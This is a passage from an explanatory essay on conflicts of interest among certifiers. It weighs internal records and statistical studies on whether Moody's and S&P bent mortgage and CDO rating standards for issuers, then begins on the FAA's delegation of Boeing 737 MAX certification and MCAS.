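In 2006 S&P raised the protection it required for investment-grade subprime tranches by 40%, and Moody's made a similar change of about 30%. Neither agency used its revised model to re-rate the mortgage securities it had already rated. Both told the Senate investigators that borrowers' actual payments were a better guide than a model. But in an October 2005 email, an S&P manager had given other reasons, namely too few staff, missing models, and worry about disrupting the market. Several colleagues confirmed those reasons in interviews.

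### A looser Aaa at Moody's

In April 2004 a committee at Moody's let analysts replace the published expected-loss limit for Aaa with a looser one when they rated some synthetic CDOs, according to the Justice Department's *Annex 1* to the 2017 settlement. The new limit was the geometric mean of the limits for Aaa and for Aa1, the next grade down. Over five years those limits were 0.0016% and 0.0171%, which gives

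√(0.0016% × 0.0171%) ≈ 0.0052%.

A tranche could now have an expected loss of $52 per $1 million, instead of $16, and still be Aaa. Moody's extended the practice to other CDOs by 2005. In May 2006 it allowed all of its structured finance groups to use either this limit or the ordinary average of the two, about $94.

The committee's minutes give a technical and a commercial reason for loosening the Aaa limit. The limit was far stricter than those for other grades when compared with the historical default rates of corporate bonds, and it had become "a serious business issue for synthetics". The technical argument may well have been right, and an agency is entitled to relax a standard that is too strict. But the committee decided not to announce the change, and Moody's did not tell investors about it, although many arrangers knew. In May 2007 its analysts began adding a penalty when Aaa CDO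 tranches served as collateral for other CDOs, because they knew that colleagues had rated those tranches to the looser limit. Moody's returned to the published limit in November 2008, again without telling investors.

The best-documented effect on actual ratings is at Moody's, which agreed that it gave Aaa to some CDO tranches that did not meet its published limit. Moody's later put the effect at about half a notch, less than a tenth of its average downgrade of structured securities in 2008. Even if the entire half notch came from Moody's bending its standards, it would explain little of those downgrades.

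Moody's mortgage ratings departed from its published method in another way. Moody's told investors that its ratings measured expected loss, but from 2001 its analysts used a tool that did not calculate expected loss for any tranche below Aaa. The tool used simple arithmetic meant to reproduce the results of an older model. One of its rules set the protection needed for a B2 rating, a low speculative grade, equal to the pool's expected loss. In an internal memorandum of January 2007, Moody's staff acknowledged that this was wrong and advised colleagues not to use the two terms interchangeably, as the topic was "pretty sensitive". That October a senior manager wrote that a first check had found the ratings "4 notches off". The manager did not say whether they were too high or too low, and nothing in the agreed statement suggests that a client had asked for the shortcut.

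The records on correlation are also mixed. In March 2004 an analyst who had consulted the banks warned senior managers that Moody's would rate none of the banks' synthetic CDOs unless its requirements became compatible with S&P's. Moody's then tested new assumptions on four CDOs. The new assumptions made two CDOs backed by mortgage securities look safer, one look about the same, and one built from other CDOs look riskier. Managers noted in 2005 that the change had made Moody's more competitive, though still stricter than S&P.

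### Analysts whom the bankers wanted replaced

Richard Michalek, a lawyer who reviewed CDO documents at Moody's, testified that Credit Suisse First Boston and Merrill Lynch had asked Moody's to assign someone else to their deals, and that a Goldman Sachs team leader later did the same while praising how thorough he was. His manager at the time confirmed this to Senate investigators. Michalek also described a meeting with Brian Clarkson, then the new head of structured finance, who had asked the banks which analysts were difficult. Clarkson said he had fired a colleague after complaints of "extreme conservatism", and asked Michalek to explain why he should keep his own job.

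Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran the derivatives group, agreed that banks pressed to have analysts removed and that she had taken analysts off certain banks' deals. She said she did it to protect the analysts from abusive bankers. When asked, she could not recall ever barring the banker instead.

Both sides therefore accept that the removals happened but disagree about the motive. A bank that can have a thorough analyst removed is choosing its certifier, much as an issuer does when it shops between agencies, and the remaining analysts learn that they could be removed for being difficult. Still, Michalek did not identify a rating that was higher because of his absence. He checked whether the legal documents matched the model, so his removal would have weakened that check more than the estimate of losses. In *Statement of Richard Michalek* (2010), he declined to judge individuals and blamed the incentives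 facing "competent and otherwise capable and rational people".

### Concessions on particular deals

Several emails record concessions on specific deals. In February 2007 a Chase banker complained that Moody's rating would be three notches below another agency's. A Moody's manager replied that a colleague was looking into adjustments to his methodology "that should be a benefit to you folks". In 2006 S&P accepted more optimistic assumptions about recoveries than its analysts liked on three Bear Stearns deals closing the same month, on the understanding that the bank would fix the problem in later deals. In June 2007 a Moody's analyst waived a published criterion "for this deal only".

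These emails come closer to proving that an agency bent its standards than any general complaint about market share, because an analyst stated the standard and then let the client miss it. They don't show whether the tranche would have been rated a grade lower without the concession. Many of the emails also mention the closing date, so the bankers may have won concessions because of time pressure as much as the agency's fear of losing their business.

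The fullest surviving record concerns *Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1*, a deal that UBS arranged. The UBS banker would not supply what S&P's analysts asked for, and an S&P senior director wrote that Vertical's deals were "likely not to perform". The tranche meant to receive a BBB rating failed S&P's cash-flow test by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). After another day's work, an analyst found a modelling mistake that had made the test too harsh, and the tranche passed. S&P rated the deal on 10 April 2007 and gave three tranches AAA, but by January 2010 every tranche was in default.

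The mistake may have been genuine, and a margin of one basis point did not matter much to a deal that failed completely. But analysts who search for errors only when a deal fails will mostly find errors that hurt the client, so their ratings will be too favourable even if every correction is right.

The agencies also refused some clients. In 2004 S&P lost a large Japanese mortgage deal to Moody's because it demanded at least 10% more protection. Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 84% in 2002 to 75% in 2003, and Clarkson mainly blamed competitors for easing their standards. When Merrill Lynch tried in 2007 to link its acceptance of a higher fee to "some middle ground" on the ratings, Moody's answered that the analysis should be independent of the fee.

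### What S&P knew in early 2007

S&P's surveillance staff, who monitored mortgage securities after they were first rated, saw the trouble early. In November 2006 the head of surveillance circulated a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals that S&P had rated that year, severely delinquent loans already equalled at least a quarter of the lowest rated tranche's protection against losses. The minutes of a January 2007 meeting record that there was a housing bubble and that it was deflating.

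On 7 February the group recommended a public warning of possible downgrades for the lower tranches of about 30 deals, and closer internal monitoring for about 20 more. Five days later a committee that included staff from the group rating new deals cut the public list to 18 tranches in 11 deals. The head of surveillance wrote that she was "fine with where we are". Several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives were stopping her from downgrading because it would hurt the ratings business. Another manager said he was told that the executive who ran structured finance, who did not work on the analytical side, had decided on only "incremental downgrades".

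S&P kept rating CDOs, including Vertical, throughout this period. A CDO's rating depends on the ratings of the mortgage tranches inside it, and S&P's analysts now expected many of those ratings to fall. Yet S&P agreed that it did not adjust its CDO criteria for the downgrades it anticipated. On 10 July it put 612 classes of subprime mortgage securities on watch for downgrade.

This episode fits the definition of bending better than anything else in the files. The ratings were more favourable than S&P's own evidence supported, and people inside the agency attributed the delay to concern for its business. The evidence of motive is weaker, because the accounts of what the executives wanted are second-hand. A manager who honestly preferred to wait for more data might also have cut the list in February. That explanation was less plausible by June, when the head of surveillance warned of possible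 defaults even at AAA.

### The agencies' defence, and what forecasters believed

Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told Congress that the firm had warned about mortgage lending since July 2003 and had tightened its assumptions. By Moody's account, its loss expectations for subprime pools and the protection it required rose by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. McDaniel accepted that his staff were overstretched, but said the market grew faster than Moody's could hire. The Senate investigators treat the public warnings as proof that the agencies knew the risks. The warnings are also evidence that the agencies did not conceal at least the general danger.

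The best defence is that almost nobody expected house prices to fall nationwide. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) argues that mistaken beliefs about house prices explain the crisis better than bad incentives do. Much of its evidence comes from people who lost money because they were wrong. Lehman Brothers analysts estimated in 2005 that a pool of subprime loans would lose about 17% if prices fell by 5% a year for three years, but they gave that scenario a probability of only 5%. The Senate report itself quotes a 2004 review in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, judged a nationwide plunge in prices unlikely.

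S&P's former CDO chief, Richard Gugliada, described an error of this kind. S&P had set the correlation between mortgage securities at 0.4, higher than the 0.3 it used for corporate bonds. After the crisis, he thought it should have been 0.8 or 0.9. In Coval and colleagues' two-bond pool, increasing the correlation from 0.4 to 0.85 raises the senior tranche's risk from 4.6% to almost 8.7%. A cautious analyst could have made the same mistake regardless of who paid for the rating.

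But the common belief does not justify an AAA rating on a CDO. A 17% loss would have spared most AAA mortgage tranches, which typically had about 20% of the bonds beneath them, but wiped out the BBB tranches that CDOs pooled. If the top CDO tranche then lost half its value, a 5% chance of that scenario would give it an expected loss of 2.5%, more than 1,500 times Moody's five-year limit for Aaa. Even an agency that shared Lehman's optimism should therefore have refused the rating. Lehman and other banks held these securities themselves, so issuer-paid firms were not the only ones that failed to do this calculation. The defence is also much weaker for early 2007, when S&P's surveillance staff no longer shared the belief.

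### Why the worst messages prove less than they seem to

Investigators had two million messages to search, so they would find 200 damaging ones even if only one in 10,000 was damaging. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations prepared charts of excerpts under headings such as "Chronic Resource Shortages". That is a reasonable way to present a case, but nobody can estimate from selected excerpts how often the agencies gave in to pressure.

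In the most famous message, from April 2007, an S&P analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". She also thought that the model captured less than half of the deal's risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults credit-rating companies*. Her message is evidence of low morale and of one analyst's doubts about the model. It doesn't show what rating the committee gave, or whether the model would have been better if investors had paid for the rating.

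Officials have also applied quotations beyond their original context. When the Justice Department announced the 2017 settlement with Moody's over mortgage securities and CDOs, it said the company had left its managing directors to resolve the "dilemma" between ratings quality and winning business. But in the agreed statement, the manager who used that word was reflecting on his experience with corporate bonds.

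The selection of records can also hide misconduct. Staff may settle a sensitive matter by telephone, and S&P kept poor records even where it had procedures. In 2005 one of its analysts complained of losing a vote on criteria to "mystery voters" who had left no "logic trail".

The settlements left the question of intent open. The government had accused S&P of misrepresenting its ratings as objective and independent of its business with the banks. S&P settled without having to admit wrongdoing, PBS reported, although Attorney General Eric Holder said it had acknowledged "improper conduct". Because the case never went to trial, the executives never had to explain under cross-examination why they had delayed E3 or shortened the February list. Moody's (2017) stressed that its own agreement contained "no finding of any violation of law". The Justice Department sued only S&P, even though its competitors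 had given top ratings to similar securities, as the NZ Herald noted, so the lawsuits are a poor guide to which agency behaved worst.

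## What statistical studies of ratings found

The agencies' emails cannot show how many ratings changed because of commercial pressure. Economists have collected hundreds or thousands of ratings and checked whether the errors followed the agencies' commercial interests. Most of these studies found that they did, but several of the results would look much the same if the agencies were honest and issuers merely chose among them.

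### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 with the results of the rating agency's own model. Later work by the same economists shows that the agency was S&P. For each CDO's pool of assets, the model estimated a loss so severe that it should occur only as often as AAA corporate bonds had defaulted in the past. Roughly, the share of the pool left after that loss could be rated AAA, so if the loss was 32.5%, up to 67.5% of the CDO qualified.

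The model itself was not unusual. In the 2009 draft of the study, Griffin and Tang report that their own simple simulation produced similar AAA shares, with a correlation of 0.82. But the correlation between the model's AAA shares and those S&P actually assigned was only 0.49. S&P's adjustments raised the AAA share in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points.

An analyst may have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager running the CDO or insurance on some of its bonds. Griffin and Tang tested several such reasons and found that they did not explain the adjustments. The best predictor was the share of the CDO that the model allowed to be rated AAA. In the fifth of CDOs where that share was lowest, the model allowed 42.6% and S&P gave 69.4%. In the fifth where it was highest, about 85%, S&P made almost no adjustment. An analyst who honestly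 distrusted the model's extreme results would have lowered the highest figures as well as raising the lowest, but S&P mostly just raised the lowest.

CDOs with larger adjustments had been downgraded further by July 2009. If the analysts had known something good about these deals that the model missed, the deals should have performed at least as well as the others. However, downgrades are an imperfect measure of performance because S&P itself decides them. If S&P returned to its model's ratings after the crisis, it would have downgraded the most heavily adjusted deals furthest, even if they lost no more money than the rest.

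S&P also rarely applied its published AAA standard. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met it. About 92% met only the standard for AA, the next letter grade down (the draft's abstract gives 91.2% and its text 92.4%). The effect was smaller than these figures suggest, because the looser standard raised the AAA share of a deal by just 2.7 percentage points. S&P applied it to nearly everyone, so it was hardly a favour to particular clients. The practice resembles Moody's undisclosed loosening of its Aaa limit. Around 1 April 2007, most new CDOs began to meet the published standard exactly, but S&P's follow-up reports on older deals kept to the old practice, which is hard to explain as an oversight.

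Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would have been BBB on average, and the whole sample would have been worth about $86 billion less. The pools could still have supported some AAA bonds. S&P could have followed its model and given AAA to a smaller tranche, and the arranger would have had to sell the rest at a higher yield.

### Two groups inside one agency

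If fees influence judgement, the people who deal with clients should be more lenient than colleagues who don't. Griffin and Tang tested this on 355 CDOs from 2002 to 2007 in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* S&P's rating group worked with the investment banks and assigned each CDO's first rating. Its surveillance group then monitored each deal using the same model and issued its first report within 180 days.

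The surveillance group assumed the CDOs were riskier. Its measure of the correlation between defaults was 14.9% higher on average. It judged the collateral at least one notch worse in 36.8% of the CDOs and at least one notch better in only 9.9%. The gap in correlation was about zero at first and widened from 2005 to 2007, when business was booming.

Griffin and Tang considered several innocent explanations for the gap. Managers often buy some of a CDO's assets after the agency assigns the rating, which can make the final pool riskier than planned, but the gap also appeared in CDOs whose pools were complete or nearly so. It appeared before 2007 too, so the collapse of the mortgage market was not the cause. Longer delays between the two reports were associated with larger falls in judged collateral quality, but not with larger changes in correlation. The common view in the industry was that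 the rating group had more staff and higher pay than the surveillance group, which counts against the explanation that surveillance staff were simply better at the job.

The comparison is useful because the agency and the model are the same on both sides, but the effect is small. In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang calculated that the surveillance group's figures would have cut the average AAA share from 67.5% to 66.0%, a drop of 1.5 points, compared with the 12.1 points that S&P added by overriding the model. The surveillance group's correlation estimates helped to predict downgrades. A one-unit increase in the correlation measure roughly doubled the odds of a worse downgrade, but the average gap was only 0.116 units, or about 9% higher odds. The surveillance group's lower opinion of the collateral did not predict downgrades.

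On the surveillance group's figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed S&P's test for AAA. Griffin and Tang think S&P ignored these warnings, but the check they describe shows only that S&P had not already downgraded the tranches before the surveillance report. S&P's internal records from early 2007 are better evidence that managers held back downgrades their staff wanted. The records also suggest that the surveillance group was itself under pressure, in which case its figures may have been too lenient as well.

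### Shopping or catering

Rating shopping and catering both produce ratings that are too high, but they differ in how much a second rating tells investors. If issuers shop among agencies that keep to their standards, a tranche with only one AAA rating is suspicious, because another agency may have refused to give it one, and a tranche with two should be safer. If agencies cater to issuers by loosening their standards to match each other, a second AAA rating is little evidence that the tranche is safer.

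Benmelech and Dlugosz found some evidence that issuers shopped for ratings. Tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite with later data. It studied 2,790 CDOs, whose AAA tranches were worth $1.8 trillion in total. Among CDOs from 2006 and 2007, when issuance was highest, those rated by both Moody's and S&P did much worse than those rated by only one of them. Across the whole period, CDOs with only one of these ratings had 0.28 times the odds of an "event of default" that CDOs with both had, or 0.37 times after adjusting for the yield investors had demanded. An event of default is a breach of conditions in the CDO's prospectus, such as a missed interest payment, so neither agency could influence it by delaying a downgrade.

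Investors had believed that CDOs with both ratings were safer, so they accepted a yield about four to five basis points lower on them. On an average deal, with $547 million of AAA bonds lasting seven years, four basis points saved the issuer 7 × 0.0004 × $547 million, or about $1.5 million. That was about three times the fee for a rating, which was around $500,000.

The two studies disagree partly because they covered different securities and periods. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked at the securities inside 534 CDOs, and their ratings data stopped before most of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues looked at the CDO tranches, with ratings up to June 2010. Ratings shopping may therefore have been more common for the securities inside CDOs than for the tranches.

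The result for CDOs also has weaknesses. Only 11.1% of the deals had a single rating, and those deals may have been unusual in ways the statistics could not capture. Before 2006 the pattern was absent or slightly reversed. When Griffin and colleagues used Moody's downgrades as the measure and controlled for yields, deals that Moody's rated without S&P did no better than the others. Issuers may also have sought a second rating mainly for marginal deals that were otherwise hard to sell. The finding is strong evidence against pure shopping, but it does not establish catering by itself.

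Griffin and colleagues found more direct evidence in 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. On the same deal, the agencies' default probabilities differed by an average of 30.3% and their default correlations by 57.2%. Those differences should have led to noticeably different AAA tranches, but the agencies agreed on the AAA rating for 96.3% of the AAA capital they both rated.

The agency with the stricter model narrowed the gap by adjusting its AAA share upward. When Moody's model allowed an AAA share ten percentage points larger than S&P's did, S&P went about seven points above its own model. When S&P's assumptions were more generous by ten points, Moody's went up by about 3.5. Moody's and S&P did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker could tell one agency what the other had offered. Arrangers also seem to have designed deals around Moody's model more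 often than S&P's, which would have left S&P with larger gaps to close.

Larger adjustments at either agency predicted more downgrades by that agency. S&P would have had an honest reason to move towards Moody's if Moody's leniency reflected favourable information that S&P's model left out, but the adjusted deals should then have done well. Where S&P had originally thought the collateral riskier than Moody's did, S&P later downgraded the CDO further than Moody's did. The agencies seem to have returned to their original opinions once there was no more business to win.

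Shopping still matters to this account, because an agency fears losing clients only if they can go elsewhere. Eric Kolchinsky, who led a CDO team at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse just one especially questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. The prospect of losing more deals to shopping gave Moody's a reason to cater to its clients.

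Griffin and Nickerson (2020) disclose that Griffin owns research and consulting firms that investigate financial fraud, and that both consult on credit ratings. These commercial interests are no reason to dismiss the studies, but the three most damaging ones on CDOs share two authors and overlapping data, so independent evidence is worth having.

### Better ratings for better clients

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, provide some, mostly from Europe. They examined 672 deals backed by mortgages and other loans, issued between 1999 and 2011, which made 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency. To summarise a whole deal in one number, they replaced each tranche's letter grade with the average yield spread that investors demanded for that grade, and then weighted by size:

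deal rating = Σ (share of the deal in tranche i) × (average spread for tranche i's grade).

A lower number means better ratings. The researchers compared this number with the volume of business between the issuer and the agency, allowing for the quality of the loans and the protection built into each deal. They also allowed for fixed differences between issuers, so that a bank with consistently better loans would not distort the result.

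Agencies gave more favorable ratings to issuers with which they did more business. An increase of one standard deviation in shared business improved the deal rating by 41% of its average value. The effect appeared at all three agencies and was larger for complicated deals with many tranches and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, as the theories of catering predict.

The direction of cause is less clear. An issuer will send more deals to an agency whose honest method happens to suit its loans, which would also produce a link between shared business and better ratings. Honest agencies disagree most about complicated deals, so issuers should shop for ratings most on those deals too. Efing and Hau's finding is therefore good evidence that clients who brought more business got better ratings, but weaker evidence that the agencies changed their standards for them.

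He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found a similar pattern in mortgage securities. Large issuers got more favourable ratings than small ones, and their securities later did worse. Investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' securities, so some seem to have noticed the problem. By contrast, CDO yields reflected neither S&P's adjustments nor the gap between its rating and surveillance groups.

None of these studies observed what clients paid. From 2010, Indian regulations required agencies, including the local subsidiaries of the big three, to report their income from each issuer. *Possible bias in ratings when rating agencies perform consulting services* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) used these reports to compare ratings of the same company by different agencies up to 2015. Agencies that also sold a company consulting or other services rated it 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not. Among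 consulting clients, those that paid more tended to have higher ratings.

Consulting clients defaulted much more often than other companies with the same rating, and the difference grew with the fees. An agency learns about a company by consulting for it, so the clients' higher ratings might have been better informed, but in that case the two groups should have defaulted about equally often. Defaults are a better test than downgrades because the agency does not decide when a company defaults.

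This finding rules out the idea that the agencies had learned good news, but not every form of selection. If an agency overrates a company in good faith, the company may well reward it with consulting work, and will also be more likely to default than its rating implies. Baghai and Becker also caution that consulting fees are correlated with total fees, so the problem may be the client's overall value to the agency rather than consulting itself.

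### The case for honest error

The evidence on mortgage securities is more favourable to the agencies. In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) studied 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, backed by 12.1 million subprime and Alt-A loans. They measured subordination, the share of a deal that ranks below the AAA bonds and absorbs losses first. Deals with riskier loans had more subordination, so the ratings did carry information.

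For loans of a given risk, the agencies demanded more protection each year up to 2004, then less from the start of 2005 until mid-2007. In that second period, the loans got riskier while the AAA share stayed flat. Moody's later pointed to its own tightening up to 2006, but Ashcraft and colleagues found that protection in subprime deals as a whole had stopped increasing by the end of 2004.

The agencies also missed simple warnings. Ashcraft and colleagues built a basic model of default from facts available when the agencies assigned the ratings, such as borrowers' credit scores and the size of their loans relative to the value of their houses. Deals that looked risky on this model did worse than their ratings implied. Deals with many "low-doc" loans, where the lender had taken the borrower's word about income, did worse still. This pattern held for deals from every year between 2001 and 2007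 and was already visible in data published before the crisis.

An error that persists through good years and bad fits an honest blind spot, or the low effort that former S&P and Moody's staff described. It would not be expected if agencies gave in to issuers only when business was booming. The decline after 2004 fits that explanation better because it coincided with the peak in deal volume, but it also fits sincere and growing optimism about house prices. Ashcraft and colleagues call their results "not conclusive" on the role of incentives.

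The final losses on AAA mortgage securities were smaller than the downgrades suggested. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) calculated that these securities had lost about 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. A downgrade records a change of opinion about future losses, and many downgraded bonds still repaid most or all of what was owed. Counting downgraded AAA tranches as failures therefore overstates how wrong the original ratings were.

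A 2.3% loss is still over a thousand times Moody's five-year limit for Aaa, which was 0.0016%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the limit applied to the average loss across all possible futures and 2008 was one of the worst. If the bonds would have lost money only in the crisis, the ratings met the limit as long as the chance of the crisis was below about 1 in 1,400. Few forecasters could have defended so low a probability, but an analyst who expected house prices to keep rising might have believed it.

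CDO ratings have no comparable defence. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009) attributes $542 billion of write-downs at financial institutions to CDOs. It blames the poor results of 735 CDOs mainly on low-quality collateral from 2006 and 2007 tied to American housing. This is consistent with the studies of S&P's adjustments. Lenient adjustments can explain why some CDOs had larger AAA tranches than similar CDOs, but nearly all of them collapsed because of the shared mistake about housing. AAA tranches 12 percentage points smaller would probably not have saved many of them.

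The two groups of studies conflict less than they appear to. Griffin and Tang measured how far S&P departed from its model for CDOs, while Ospina and Uhlig measured how much investors lost on mortgage bonds. An agency could have been roughly right about most AAA mortgage bonds and still have relaxed its standards for CDOs made from the tranches below them, where small errors had larger effects.

In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, Mandel (2020) defends the issuer-pays model more broadly. Mandel combined Moody's and S&P's records for mortgage securities and CDOs rated in 2006 and found that, ten years later, those with higher ratings had defaulted less often. The agencies had therefore ranked the securities correctly even in the worst episode on record, which helps an investor choosing between two bonds. But the ranking would also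 be correct if every rating were several notches too high, and a bank that set its capital by those ratings would then have held too little.

Mandel also argues that investors correct for bias by preferring bonds with several ratings and demanding higher yields on the rest, which reduces the pressure on agencies to please issuers. But this preference misled CDO investors, because deals with two ratings did worse. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) gives preliminary evidence that buyers of subprime securities also trusted ratings too much, since prices followed ratings more closely than the ratings' ability to predict defaults justified.

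Mandel also suggests judging a rating agency by whether it followed its published methods, which he argues anyone can check. He thinks nobody can fairly judge an agency by how its ratings turn out, because the future is uncertain. His test is sensible for any certifier. S&P's CDO ratings failed it, since almost none of the AAA ratings before April 2007 met the published criterion.

### Borrowers who pay more after a downgrade

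The agencies have said that their inaccurate ratings were confined to complex securities. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested this claim on corporate loans that are ordinary except that the contract ties the interest rate to the borrower's credit rating. A downgrade can therefore cost the borrower money immediately.

In 2005, for example, the Walt Disney Company arranged a $2.25 billion credit line on which it paid 0.13 percentage points above a benchmark rate if its rating was A+ or A, and 0.14 points if it was A−. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, while one from A to A− would have cost up to about $225,000 a year. An agency that ignores its client's interests should treat the two downgrades alike.

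Herpfer and Maturana followed 1,988 such loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, 2.6% of borrowers were downgraded. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of one was 0.67 percentage points lower, a drop of about a quarter. Among borrowers that were downgraded, those facing the higher cost were downgraded around 155 days later. The effect was stronger for clients likely to be more profitable to the agency, and when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate.

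This design removes much of the ambiguity in the earlier studies. It mostly compares the same borrower at different times after it has chosen its agency, so ratings shopping cannot easily explain the result. In a stricter version that compared only different times within the same loan, the effect roughly doubled. Herpfer and Maturana found no such effect for loans whose interest depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings.

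They also tested whether the result arose because borrowers were hiding bad news. Between mid-2014 and the end of 2015, commodity prices halved, and oil and mining companies were visibly in trouble. The agencies downgraded more of these companies, but mainly those they could downgrade at little cost to themselves. The result was not confined to borrowers about to lose their investment-grade rating, whose investors might have preferred the agency to wait.

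The evidence that the agencies responded to their clients' costs is stronger than the evidence that the resulting ratings were badly wrong. If the agencies spared borrowers who deserved a downgrade, those borrowers should have been closer to default than others with the same rating. Herpfer and Maturana found this clearly in only one of two versions of the test.

The lenders who made the loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged a margin over the benchmark rate that was about 6% (roughly 0.04 percentage points) higher when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. Investors who bought the loans later seem to have been less alert to the problem, though only 75 of the loans had resale prices.

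The link between the cost of a downgrade and its likelihood was no weaker after S&P settled with the Justice Department in February 2015. It had been fairly stable since 2001, including through the financial crisis. But the data end in December 2016, a month before Moody's settled. If the sample was spread evenly over time, the seven quarters after S&P's settlement contain only about 60 cases of a downgrade affecting a loan, too few to detect a modest improvement. The settlements also concerned mortgage securities and CDOs, and an agency might have tightened its procedures there first. Herpfer and Maturana note that the SEC alleged in 2022 that catering had returned to mortgage securities as well.

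Even a very close correlation with fees could not show what an analyst intended. A company facing an expensive downgrade has good reason to argue harder, send more documents and promise to cut its debts, and the analyst may be sincerely persuaded. A committee that knows the client will object may ask for one more quarter of results and believe it is being careful. These are still cases of bending if the rating ends up too high as a result. To prove fraud, a prosecutor would have to show what particular people believed when they voted, and an average over thousands of ratings cannot show that.

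## What inquiries found about the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

The evidence about how the 737 MAX was approved comes from official inquiries, whose investigators read documents and interviewed the people involved. Economists could compare thousands of credit ratings, but the 737 MAX 8 received only one type certificate, so nobody can test statistically whether its certifiers favoured Boeing. The main inquiries reported between October 2019 and February 2021. Their reports mostly agree about what happened, but they disagree about how much it mattered that Boeing employed many of the people who approved its design.

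### The software

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the MAX's larger engines and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots, when a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and could activate repeatedly. In March 2016 Boeing gave it more power to move the tail at low speed. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in both crashes, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

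### How delegation to Boeing grew

The FAA at first kept most of the certification work, delegating 28 of 87 tasks (32%) to Boeing's ODA unit in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). Both counts come from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The delegated work included the flight-control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, which describes the inspector general's later audit.

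This growth is weak evidence that anything went wrong. The Special Committee counted 93 certification plans and found that the FAA had kept 58 of them at the start. It calls such a shift typical of large projects. FAA policy is to delegate more as the agency comes to trust the company's designees. The 87% figure was not unusually high either. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

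What the FAA delegated matters more. It had meant the ODA programme for low-risk, well-understood designs, so that its own staff could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of certification experts from the United States and other countries. The panel found that the FAA had handed over safety documents about MCAS that it had originally kept. The FAA had also let Boeing's unit accept some of the certification plans, which did not seem common at other companies, though the panel had not checked exhaustively.

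The Special Committee stresses that the FAA delegated approval of the flight controls to Boeing's unit only after several years of design review. But *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, part of those controls, until after the first crash.

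The FAA also had few people to check the unit's work. The multinational panel counted 45 employees in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, of whom only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. The office supervised about 1,500 unit members, or more than 60 for each engineer. The inspector general counted 42 employees, including 23 engineers who did certification work as well as oversight. The Special Committee lists 1,004 unit members as working in engineering, and even that smaller number is about 42 for each of the 24 FAA engineers. In 2015 the inspector general had found that the FAA's oversight of ODAs across the industry often turned up minor problems, such as paperwork errors, rather than risks to critical systems.

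Three unions representing FAA staff warned about this in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX. They wrote that the office focused on meeting Boeing's certification needs and devoted few resources to oversight, and that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had an interest in more FAA jobs, but the MAX soon became an example of what they feared.

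### What unit members knew and did not report

The House staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. They describe four instances in which unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests, but acknowledge that not all of them broke FAA rules or guidance.

The first dates from June 2013, when Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to "speed trim", a system already in use on earlier 737s. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A unit member agreed with the plan, and the House staff have no evidence that the member told the FAA about it.

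The member's agreement to this description looks more like deference to Boeing, the member's employer, than a mistaken judgement. The minutes give a commercial reason for the wording, and someone acting for the FAA should not have helped Boeing reduce the FAA's scrutiny. But the minutes record the meeting's reasons, not necessarily the member's own, and the member could have agreed on technical grounds. The description was not plainly false, since the Special Committee itself calls MCAS an extension of the speed trim system, although elsewhere it calls it a new software function.

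Boeing had a financial incentive to avoid a requirement for simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, if the FAA had required such training for pilots moving from the previous model, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the cuts could have totaled at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if it had exercised every option. The FAA was more likely to require the training if a function on the MAX looked new.

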